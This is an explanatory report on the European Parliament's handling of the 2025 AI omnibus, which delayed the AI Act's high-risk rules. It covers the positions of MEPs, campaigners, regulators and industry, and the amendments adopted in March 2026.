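# The European Parliament's response to the 2025 digital omnibus and the delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules

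## What the Commission proposed in November 2025

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), or AI omnibus, on 19 November 2025 as COM(2025) 836. It was a bill to amend the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main purpose was to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. On the same day the Commission published a second bill, the data omnibus, to ease EU data, privacy and cybersecurity law. Both bills needed the approval of the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected by EU citizens, and the Council, which represents the national governments. The two institutions amended the AI omnibus and adopted it in 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

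### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The lowest covers the great majority of systems, which face few duties or none. High-risk systems are one level below the banned practices. Companies may sell them in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. The provider, which is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must check that the system meets these requirements before it goes on sale. In some cases an outside body carries out this check, called a "conformity assessment". The deployer, which is an organisation that uses the system professionally,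 has lighter duties, such as choosing trained staff to oversee it. No more than 5 to 15% of AI applications are high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), an analysis that accompanied the two bills.

Annex III systems are high-risk because of how they are used, and Annex I systems because of the product they belong to. Annex III covers, for example, software that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates borrowers or identifies people by their faces, as well as some systems used in policing and border control. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. An AI system falls under it if the system is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. In a hospital, a program that ranks applicants for a nursing post is an Annex III system, and one that guides a surgical robot is an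 Annex I system.

A provider may conclude that its system, although listed in Annex III, poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The system is then exempt from the high-risk requirements, but the AI Act of 2024 obliged the provider to register it in a public EU database, which lets outsiders see who has used the exemption.

The Act's rules apply in stages. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, applied from 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were to follow on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

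### The two committees and the path of a bill

Parliament does its detailed work on laws in committees. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) handles rules for goods and services in the single market. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) handles fundamental rights, data protection, policing and migration. Both led on the original AI Act because it spans their remits. The Act is structured as a product safety law and rests on the EU's single-market powers, but it also aims to protect fundamental rights, and Annex III covers many uses of AI in policing and border control.

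Parliament kept the joint procedure for the AI omnibus. Under this procedure, the two committees write a single report and vote on it together, with one rapporteur, or lead drafter, from each. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, was rapporteur for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, was rapporteur for LIBE. Both names appear on the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the report the committees sent to plenary. The committees on legal affairs and on culture and education contributed opinions, and the transport committee sent a letter.

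Parliament's rapporteurs draft amendments to a bill like this, and "shadow rapporteurs" negotiate them on behalf of the other political groups. After the committee vote, the plenary of all MEPs approves a negotiating position, while the Council settles its own. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must each approve the result. For the AI omnibus, all this had to happen in under nine months, because the rules for Annex III systems would start on their original date unless the omnibus took effect before 2 August 2026.

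### Why the timetable slipped

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product rules by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are voluntary, but without them a provider must work out for itself what requirements such as adequate human oversight mean in engineering terms. It may also have to pay an outside assessor where a standard would have let it assess its own system. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025 to match the final law. The Commission noted in its working document that the two bodies missed the deadline of 31 August 2025.

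Many national governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and to set penalties. This affected conformity assessments, because some of these authorities license the outside bodies that carry them out. If a product needs an outside certificate, the company cannot sell it until its own country has such a body, unless the company finds one in another member state.

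The Commission had also not finished its guidance. When it published the bill, it listed twelve sets of guidelines it was still preparing, including one on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. In its consultations, businesses of all sizes said they were worried about meeting the timetable for the high-risk rules, and several business representatives asked the Commission to revise it. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

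### The readiness decision

The European Commission proposed replacing the two original start dates for the high-risk rules with dates tied to a decision of its own. It would first assess whether companies had adequate support to comply, then confirm its finding in a formal readiness decision. Support could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission may adopt where standards are missing. The high-risk rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. Even if the Commission had made no decision, the rules would start for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 at the latest, and for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028.

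If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules would have started six months later for Annex III systems, on 1 September 2027, and twelve months later for Annex I systems, on 1 March 2028. If it had adopted the decision on 1 September 2027, those periods would have ended on 1 March 2028 and 1 September 2028. The rules would instead have started on the latest dates the proposal allowed, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would therefore not have changed the start date for Annex III systems, nor would one after 2 August 2027 have changed it for Annex I systems. The longest possible postponement was 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems.

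This gave the Commission wide discretion. The proposal set no test for what counted as adequate and no deadline for the Commission's decision. Under its wording, guidelines alone might have been enough. A company that sells recruitment software could have learned only six months ahead when the rules would start to apply to it. Parliament and the Council later replaced the mechanism with fixed dates.

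The start date also determines which systems are exempt from the rules. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed to tie this exemption to the new dates, and explained that if one unit was on the market in time, all later units of the same type and model would also be exempt. If the rules began on the latest date, a provider that launched a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged to private employers without ever meeting the requirements. The exemption had an end date, 2 August 2030, only for systems meant for public authorities.

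### Other changes to the AI Act

Since February 2025, every provider and deployer has had to ensure "AI literacy", a sufficient understanding of AI among the staff who work with it. The Commission proposed to remove this duty from companies. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage training. People who oversee high-risk systems would still need training. The Commission also proposed that providers who judge their Annex III systems not to be high-risk should no longer have to register them in the public database. These providers would still have to write down their reasoning and show it to authorities on request.

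A third change concerned special categories of personal data, such as health, ethnicity or religion, which EU law generally bars companies from processing. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to find and correct bias. Without data on ethnicity, for instance, a provider can hardly test whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. The Commission proposed to extend the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and to require only that the processing be "necessary", rather than "strictly necessary" as in the AI Act. Companies could still use the data only if synthetic or anonymous data would not suffice. They would still have to keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

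The proposal would give small mid-cap companies the simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines that smaller firms already have. These companies are too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but employ fewer than 750 people. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, would become the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would continue to supervise Annex I products. The Commission expected the AI Office to take on at least 230 systems, plus up to 100 inside platforms. It estimated that the office would need 53 posts for this work and a new EU-level test environment.

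The last main change concerned the marking of AI-generated content. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect. The Commission proposed giving providers until 2 February 2027 to comply for systems already on the market by that date in August, because businesses had complained that adding marks to existing systems was costly and difficult.

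### What the Commission expected to save

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, the formal comparison of policy options that usually accompanies a major bill, because it regarded the amendments as technical. It did estimate savings of up to €433.2 million a year, including €3.7 million for public authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, puts the savings at up to €429.5 million a year, which equals the Commission's maximum without the public authorities' share.

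| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later start of the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Relief for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End of the registration duty | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| AI Office as supervisor | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

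More than half of the maximum depends on the assumption that the literacy duty costs the average company €1,000 a year on top of the training it would pay for anyway. The Commission had no direct measurement of this cost. Over a third of the companies in its survey put it at anything up to €10,000, and the Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were over-represented among them.

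The figure for the later start also rests on little evidence. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed members of the AI Pact, a group of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. Asked what would happen to their costs without standards, 20% expected a rise of more than 80%, about 13% a rise of 50 to 80%, and about 27% a rise of 20 to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Counting that last group as zero gives the Commission's average of 34%. This is cautious, but the sample is small and the Commission applied the average to a cost base from 2021.

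Abolishing the registration duty would save only €100 per company and less than €150,000 across the whole EU, yet it became one of the most contested parts of the bill. The European Commission conceded that postponing the high-risk rules could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It considered this proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been practically impossible or extremely costly.

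### The data omnibus

The companion bill, COM(2025) 837, would affect AI mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Companies that train AI models on material from the internet cannot practically ask everyone in it for consent, so they tend to rely on "legitimate interest", which means showing that they need the data and that their interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A new Article 88c, in the wording quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), would confirm that companies can use this basis for the "development and operation of an AI system", unless other EU or national law requires consent. They would still have to weigh the interests involved. They would also have to keep the data to a minimum, be open about how they use it and grant an unconditional right to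 object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. A further amendment would allow special categories of personal data to remain in AI systems where removing them is not feasible. This exception would cover AI development and operation in general, whereas the AI omnibus would allow such data only for work on bias.

Other amendments reach beyond AI. The Commission wanted to write into the GDPR what Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, called a "subjective, entity-driven approach" to personal data. Information would count as personal only for a holder with realistic means of identifying the person behind it, so the GDPR could apply to a dataset when one company holds it but not when another does. According to Lexgo, a legal information site, companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach. They would report it through a single EU entry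 point. Cookie rules would move from the older ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR, and websites would not have to ask for consent for some low-risk purposes. The bill would also merge most rules on data sharing into the Data Act and repeal four older laws. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission estimated that the simplification measures would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It estimated separately that European Business Wallets, a digital identity tool for companies proposed at the same time, could save €150 billion a year. Parliament sent the data omnibus to LIBE and the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, so IMCO has no lead role on it.

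## How MEPs, campaigners, regulators and industry reacted

### Letters before the proposal

On 22 September 2025, two months before the Commission published the AI omnibus, Commission director Yvo Volman told LIBE that an "overall moratorium" on the AI Act was "not on the table", according to Euronews (2025). Businesses were then asking for a two-year pause, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on EU competitiveness, had suggested a pause the week before. The bill was narrowly consistent with Volman's statement because it postponed only part of the Act.

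A draft of the digital package leaked in early November, and three political groups wrote to the Commission within days. Some of their objections concern passages in the draft that the Commission then dropped.

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, wrote first. Six MEPs signed the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025) on 11 November, including Brando Benifei, IMCO's rapporteur on the original AI Act, and Birgit Sippel, the group's coordinator in LIBE. They opposed any delay, arguing that it would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act addresses, and wanted the Commission to finish the standards and guidance instead. They also opposed weaker registration duties, wanted companies to do more on AI literacy, and were concerned about wider use of sensitive data to correct bias. Their red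 line was Article 27, which obliges some deployers of high-risk systems to assess their effect on fundamental rights. They would accept streamlining only where it reduced needless overlap or unjustified burdens.

The Greens/EFA group followed a day later with *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025). Its signatories included Anna Cavazzini, who chairs IMCO, and Kim van Sparrentak, the group's shadow rapporteur on the AI Act. They objected that a delay would reward whoever had slowed down the standards and remove the incentive to finish them. The Commission's proposal partly met this objection by setting the latest dates on which the high-risk rules could start to apply. Once those dates were certain to apply, companies could gain nothing more from late standards.

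Renew Europe's letter, also dated 12 November, dealt mostly with the GDPR. According to Stieffatre's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*, five Renew MEPs, including Svenja Hahn, the group's IMCO coordinator, asked the Commission to withdraw whatever conflicted with fundamental rights and privacy. They also asked it not to weaken oversight of the riskiest AI systems. The leaked draft would have protected sensitive data only if it directly revealed details such as a person's religion or health, and not if a company inferred those details. S&D had also called this unacceptable. The Commission removed the change before publication, and Renew credited its letter in a press release, *Digital Omnibus* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2025).

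### The political groups after publication

The European People's Party (EPP), the largest group with 188 MEPs, welcomed the package on 19 November and urged Parliament and the Council to adopt it quickly. Eva Maydell argued in the EPP Group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025) that spending on "ticking a box" took money away from innovation. Van Sparrentak accused the Commission of giving in to the Trump administration and large technology companies. In the Greens/EFA press release *Digital Omnibus*, she proposed helping businesses instead through clearer guidance, helpdesks and a single EU enforcement agency for the largest companies.

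Renew was divided along the lines of the two committees' work. Hahn, who spoke for the group in IMCO, called the package "much needed simplification". Fabienne Keller, its coordinator in LIBE, supported simplification but warned that some provisions eroded key principles of the GDPR and could lead to more discriminatory use of data.

Renew's votes mattered because S&D, the Greens and The Left were already planning to reject the proposals, according to Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The news agency thought the EPP might turn to the far right for a majority, as it had on the EU's corporate due diligence law.

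MEPs debated the package in plenary on 25 November (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2025). Irena Joveva, a Slovenian vice-chair of Renew, supported removing duplicate rules. But she compared the package to a tariff negotiation in which the Commission was offering citizens' data as currency, according to a summary from her office (2025). She referred to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who had made lower steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on softer EU rules for American companies. Like much of the early criticism, her speech concerned the data omnibus more than the AI omnibus.

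### The two rapporteurs

Parliament planned to give the amendments to the committees that had worked on the original laws, so the bill went to IMCO and LIBE, according to MLex's *EU Parliament plans to use same committees on digital changes*. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported the appointment of Kokalari and McNamara on 19 January. Both already belonged to the committees' joint working group on the AI Act, which McNamara co-chaired.

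Kokalari wrote on LinkedIn that she would tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules" that hold back the development and use of AI. She had already worked on this problem in her report on AI in the financial sector, which Parliament put to a vote on the day of the plenary debate. In the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to address inconsistencies around the AI Act, including through the omnibus.

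McNamara put more weight on safeguards. In a statement published by the Irish news site Gript, he accepted that speed mattered, because the high-risk rules would otherwise apply from August, but said that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". He wanted amendments that made the Act easier to apply without weakening its core protections.

He also said that, after a recent controversy over "nudification" tools, he would explore whether the AI Act should ban the use of AI to make or alter intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's bill did not include this idea, which later became the nudifier ban. Children's rights organisations asked for a similar ban in February, in a joint letter that Eurochild (2026) published.

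### The LIBE hearing and the role of large technology companies

LIBE held its first hearing on the package on 26 January. Almost all the groups criticised the Commission, according to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"*. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, was more cautious than his group's press release. He said it was still unclear whether the draft would bring legal certainty, and he urged MEPs not to let the AI Act's timetable rush them. Before the proposal, he had also argued that constant talk of rewriting the Act creates uncertainty, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*.

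McNamara said that many of the changes mirrored requests from large American technology companies. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that he asked whether EU rules would now last only until "powerful lobby groups" or foreign governments objected to them. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish S&D member, asked the Commission for records of its reasons for reopening laws not yet fully in force. Renate Nikolay, deputy head of the Commission's digital department, replied that the Commission had consulted for months and listened to European businesses. She added that the AI Act would face problems if the Commission ignored the missing standards.

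Twelve days earlier, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had published an analysis making the same charge as McNamara. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), they compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations, and concluded that the companies had shaped the package article by article.

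A comparison of texts can show that the companies got much of what they asked for, but it is weaker evidence of why the Commission agreed, because European firms had asked for some of the same things. The European AI Forum welcomed a text containing "many of the proposals we called for" (*Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies*, 2025). The large companies did not get everything they wanted. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which the Act treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). It had also wanted the Commission to change how the Act's copyright provisions apply outside the EU.

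### The registration duty

Campaigners at first opposed the whole package. Agence Europe's *Digital Omnibus* reported that 127 civil society organisations and trade unions had condemned it in a joint letter published on 11 November 2025. They asked the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act, the GDPR or other core digital rights laws. By February 2026 many of them were focusing on one clause, which abolished the registration duty for providers who judge their Annex III systems not to be high-risk.

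Access Now's open letter, *A call to EU legislators*, asked MEPs and governments to keep the registration duty in Article 49(2) of the AI Act. Its 60 signatories included trade unions, academics and Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act as Benifei's adviser. They argued that registration prevents providers from evading the Act's main obligations, and that removing it would make the Act much harder to enforce. According to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*, they also thought the saving of €100 per company, or about two and a half hours of work, was too small to justify removing the duty.

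The dispute is mainly about who could discover a wrong assessment. Suppose a company makes software that sorts job applications and wrongly decides that the software performs only a preparatory task. It can then sell the product without meeting the high-risk requirements on data quality or human oversight. The employers who buy it will probably rely on the company's judgement. An applicant the software ranks low is unlikely to know that it exists, let alone that its maker has claimed an exemption.

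The Commission answered that authorities could still ask for the company's written assessment. This helps only an authority that already suspects a mistake. With a public register, an official, a journalist or a competitor could look through the exemptions and pick out the doubtful ones. The register would be small enough to search, with about 1,500 companies by the Commission's count.

Registration is a limited safeguard. The register shows what providers claim, which may be false, and it omits providers who ignore the duty or believe their systems fall outside Annex III altogether. It is therefore better at exposing honest mistakes and optimistic readings of the law than deliberate evasion. Even so, the campaigners had the better argument, because abolishing registration would have saved so little.

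At the January hearing, Sippel went further and criticised the rule that lets companies classify their own systems. The 2024 AI Act already contained that rule, but the omnibus would have removed the public record of those classifications.

### Sensitive data and AI literacy

The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the registration duty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on 20 January. In a press release the next day, they supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but insisted that simplification must not lower protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

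A central concern for the EDPB and EDPS was the wider exception for special categories of personal data, Pingen explained in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. The two bodies recommended two conditions, according to the legal news site Mondaq: the use of the data must be strictly necessary, and the possible harm from bias must be serious enough to justify it. They did not ask legislators to drop the exception. A hiring tool that might reject applicants of one ethnicity would presumably meet the second condition, while an app that recommends music probably would not.

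Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian S&D member and a rapporteur for the data omnibus, made a more basic objection at the hearing. The GDPR applies the same rules whatever technology a company uses. Kaljurand argued that an exception for AI implies that AI processes sensitive data more safely than other software and so needs fewer safeguards. Ana Gallego Torres, who heads the Commission's justice department, replied that developing AI would not in itself count as a legitimate interest and that companies would still have to meet the GDPR's conditions. That reply addressed training AI on personal data in general, but not why work on bias should have its own exception. The best reason is the practical one behind the original rule, that providers need sensitive data to find bias. The authorities' two conditions allow for that need while keeping the exception narrow.

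The EDPB and EDPS also wanted companies to remain responsible for their employees' AI literacy, as the National Law Review reported. They supported the EU-level test environment, provided that data protection authorities took part.

Several other organisations took similar positions, according to Niestadt's briefing for Parliament. The Standing Committee of European Doctors asked to keep the strict necessity standard, registration and the literacy duty. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to all three changes, the delay and the relief for small mid-caps. It argued that the two omnibus bills went far beyond "targeted modification".

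### Industry's case for a delay

Industry based its case on the missing standards, guidance and national authorities. In February, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the digital technology industry, argued that compliance was "not realistically possible" without them. Some support came from the companies that carry out conformity assessments, which earn money from the rules. Hanane Taidi, who directs the TIC Council, their representative body, told Euronews in November that the lack of national authorities was holding up the approval of these companies.

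Businesses disagreed about how to set the new dates. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards and official guidance were available, because small firms depend on them. CCIA Europe wanted the latest dates in the Commission's proposal to become fixed dates. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The table applies three of these approaches to Annex III systems, assuming the Commission would adopt its readiness decision on the day the standards were ready.

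| Approach | Start if standards are ready on 1 March 2027 | Start if standards are ready on 1 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| CCIA Europe | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Connect Europe and GSMA | 1 March 2028 | 1 December 2028 |

With CCIA Europe's fixed dates, companies would know years ahead when the rules began, but they would get the longest possible delay even if the standards arrived early. If the standards arrived late, small firms would have to comply without standards to follow, which SMEunited wanted to avoid. Connect Europe and GSMA's formula would prevent that, but late standards could then delay the rules indefinitely unless legislators added a final date.

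Opponents of the delay focused on the people high-risk systems affect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned in the same Euronews article that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Damini Satija of Amnesty International said the package would make it harder to detect and challenge automated decisions about benefits, jobs and education. Eurochild and its co-signatories asked for an exception that would keep the original dates for any system likely to affect children. Under that exception, a provider of exam-scoring software would have had to comply from August 2026 without harmonised standards.

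Both sides saw a risk in combining the delay with other amendments. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) noted that Parliament had needed nearly nine months just to settle its position on an earlier omnibus, on sustainability rules. That was longer than the AI bill had for its whole procedure. Caroli wrote that if the bill came too late, the original high-risk rules might apply for a few months and then stop applying.

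DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to split the bill so that legislators could pass the delay at once and take longer over the rest, allowing deeper reform. It said that manufacturers of machinery and medical devices were already struggling with overlapping checks under the AI Act and product safety law, and that a rushed bill would leave that problem in place for years.

### The missing impact assessment

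The European Commission considered its amendments too technical to need an impact assessment. Two months before the bill, in a resolution of 11 September 2025 on the single market, Parliament had urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals, and said that simplification must not weaken digital rights or consumer protection.

The Commission's own guidelines also gave grounds for an assessment, which they require when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission can choose between policy options. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, proposals in the Commission's annual work programme should normally have one too, and the 2025 programme had announced a digital omnibus.

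The bill is hard to describe as wholly technical. SMEunited and CCIA Europe disagreed over how to postpone the rules, and the choice would affect when people gained protection. The bill would also have moved supervisory powers from national authorities to the AI Office. The Commission had a better excuse for not carrying out a full assessment, which would have taken time that legislators needed before August 2026. It did consult briefly, through a four-week call for evidence on the digital omnibus that closed on 14 October, five weeks before it published the bill.

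Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Greens/EFA member, said that the lack of an assessment raised serious doubts about whether the Commission had properly considered fundamental rights. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, went further. In *AI Omnibus*, published on 11 February 2026, it cited a "dangerous procedural deficit" and the lack of evidence on how the new Act was working, and asked Parliament and the Council to reject the bill entirely, or at least to keep the registration duty.

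IMCO had meanwhile requested a study of its own. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026) separated the package's purely administrative simplifications from its substantive changes. It found that the Commission's changes tended to weaken EU standards on data protection and the supervision of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"*. This contradicted the Commission's description of its amendments as technical, but Parliament published the study on 24 February, after the 13 February deadline for MEPs to submit amendments to the AI omnibus.

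## The joint committee report and the votes of March 2026

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint report, A10-0073/2026, on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. On 26 March the plenary approved it as Parliament's negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. MEPs accepted the delay of the high-risk rules but set fixed dates. They also kept the registration duty and added the nudifier ban. On AI in medical devices, toys and other regulated products, they loosened the AI Act much further than the Commission had proposed.

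### From the February draft to the March compromise

Kokalari and McNamara's draft report of 5 February, published in Dutch as the European Parliament's *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening tot wijziging van de Verordeningen* (2026), had only 24 amendments because it covered only the points on which the two rapporteurs could agree, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. The draft put "no real brake" on the Commission's ambitions, according to the agency's earlier article, *Revision of AI Act*.

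Other MEPs, including the shadow rapporteurs, then tabled amendments numbered up to at least 450, according to the catalogue entry for the European Parliament's *Amendments 318*. Several groups wanted deeper cuts for industry. The EPP wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, and Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial and business-to-business AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. The European Conservatives and Reformers (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP, wanted lighter rules for systems with no safety function. Together the three groups were close to a majority, which probably strengthened the EPP's position in talks with S&D and the Greens.

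By 11 March the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had agreed on most of a compromise. Stieffatre reported in *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* that they had added the nudifier ban and changed the treatment of product laws. The table compares the February draft with the report the committees adopted a week after the compromise.

| Point | Rapporteurs' draft, 5 February | Committee report, 18 March |
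|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Fixed dates | Same fixed dates |
| Registration duty | Abolished, as the Commission proposed | Kept, with shorter entries |
| AI literacy | Companies must promote it | Companies must support its improvement |
| Marking by existing generative AI systems | By 2 February 2027, as the Commission proposed | By 2 November 2026 |
| AI in medical devices, toys and similar products | AI Act applies directly | AI requirements apply through product laws |
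| Nudifier ban | None | Added |

The rapporteurs also had to declare which lobbyists' input they had used. Their list grew from five names in February to more than twenty in March. It included Google, Microsoft and IBM, but also Access Now and EDRi, which had campaigned against parts of the bill.

### Fixed dates for the high-risk rules

Amendments 77 to 80 removed the readiness decision from the bill. The latest dates in the Commission's proposal became the only dates, so Annex III systems would have to comply from 2 December 2027 and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. In their explanatory statement, the rapporteurs argued that a delay was necessary because the standards, guidelines and arrangements for conformity assessment were late. They wanted fixed dates for "legal certainty and predictability". A company could then plan its compliance work from the day the law passed, instead of waiting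 for a Commission decision that might leave it six months to prepare.

In return, Parliament gave up the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had declared readiness on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules would have applied to Annex III systems three months earlier than under Parliament's text, and to Annex I systems five months earlier. People applying for jobs or loans would have gained protection sooner.

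That loss is probably small. The Commission had no duty to adopt an early decision and would have faced pressure from companies that wanted the full delay. The standards bodies had also already missed one deadline. Without an early decision, the Commission's proposal would have led to the same dates as Parliament's, with more uncertainty beforehand.

Fixed dates do not ensure that the standards will be ready on time. Parliament added a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, saying that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". But a recital creates no enforceable duty, and the rules would start even if the standards were still missing. BEUC (2026), which opposed the delay altogether, asked Parliament and the Council at least to make it "unconditional and non-renewable". The fixed dates made the delay unconditional, but ruling out a renewal is harder because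 legislators can always amend the law again.

The law firm Slaughter and May also pointed out in its *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) that companies might rush to launch products before the deadline, because systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt. A date known well in advance makes this easier to plan. The Left group tried to amend the clause containing the exemption, but the plenary rejected its amendment by 542 votes to 76.

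The ECR and Patriots for Europe, a far-right group, wanted a longer delay. They proposed 2 August 2028 for Annex III systems as well, according to ERTICO, a European association for smart transport. The plenary rejected both groups' amendments to the start dates by more than two to one.

### Registration and AI literacy

Parliament kept the registration duty in Article 49(2) of the AI Act but deleted two items from the entry required by Annex VIII: the provider's summary of its reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. A provider would still have to name the legal condition for its exemption. A journalist could therefore find out that the maker of a CV-sorting tool claims it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the entry would not include the maker's reasons for that claim.

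This preserves the public record of who uses the exemption, the main benefit campaigners had sought. But it makes doubtful claims harder to spot and saves companies almost nothing, since they must write down their reasons anyway. In *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch later criticised the shorter entries in the final law on similar grounds, arguing that regulators, researchers and affected people would have less information to check providers' classifications.

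On AI literacy, Parliament sought a compromise between the existing duty and the Commission's plan to remove it. Parliament's Article 4 would require companies to "take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy", but they would not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. An employer could probably comply by offering suitable training, even if some employees learned little from it. The Commission would have to publish guidance on how to comply. Keeping the duty meant giving up part of the Commission's largest estimated saving, although Parliament did not calculate how much.

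### Sensitive data and bias

Parliament's Article 4a sets two tests for using special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems could use such data only where "strictly necessary". Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other systems and models, could use it where "necessary", but only to address bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. All other safeguards would apply to both groups.

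Oddly, the developer of a hiring tool would have to meet the stricter test, while an employer who uses it to screen applicants would have to meet only the looser one. After the plenary vote, Parliament said in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that companies could process the data "only when strictly necessary". Article 4a is less strict, although one of Parliament's recitals uses the stricter wording for everyone.

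The data protection authorities had asked for a strict necessity standard and for a limit to serious cases of bias. Parliament largely accepted the limit, but applied the standard only to providers of high-risk systems. The Left proposed changing the rules for the second group, but the plenary rejected the proposal by 522 votes to 90.

### Other changes to companies' duties and supervision

Parliament cut the extra time that existing generative AI systems would get to mark their output, from six months to three. The Left wanted no extra time, but lost by 540 votes to 67.

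Parliament's version of Article 25(2) would also require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to cooperate with a company that builds the model into a high-risk system. The provider would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures that could affect high-risk uses, and give reasonable access for testing. A small firm that builds an exam-scoring tool on a large language model needs this information because it cannot inspect how the model was developed. A provider that refused to cooperate could be fined, but it could avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

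Parliament kept the fundamental rights assessments in Article 27, which S&D had treated as non-negotiable, but let deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessments they already carry out. This fits S&D's condition that streamlining should remove only needless overlap.

Small mid-cap companies would get lower caps on most fines, but not on fines for banned practices. Parliament excluded providers of the most powerful general-purpose models from the lower caps.

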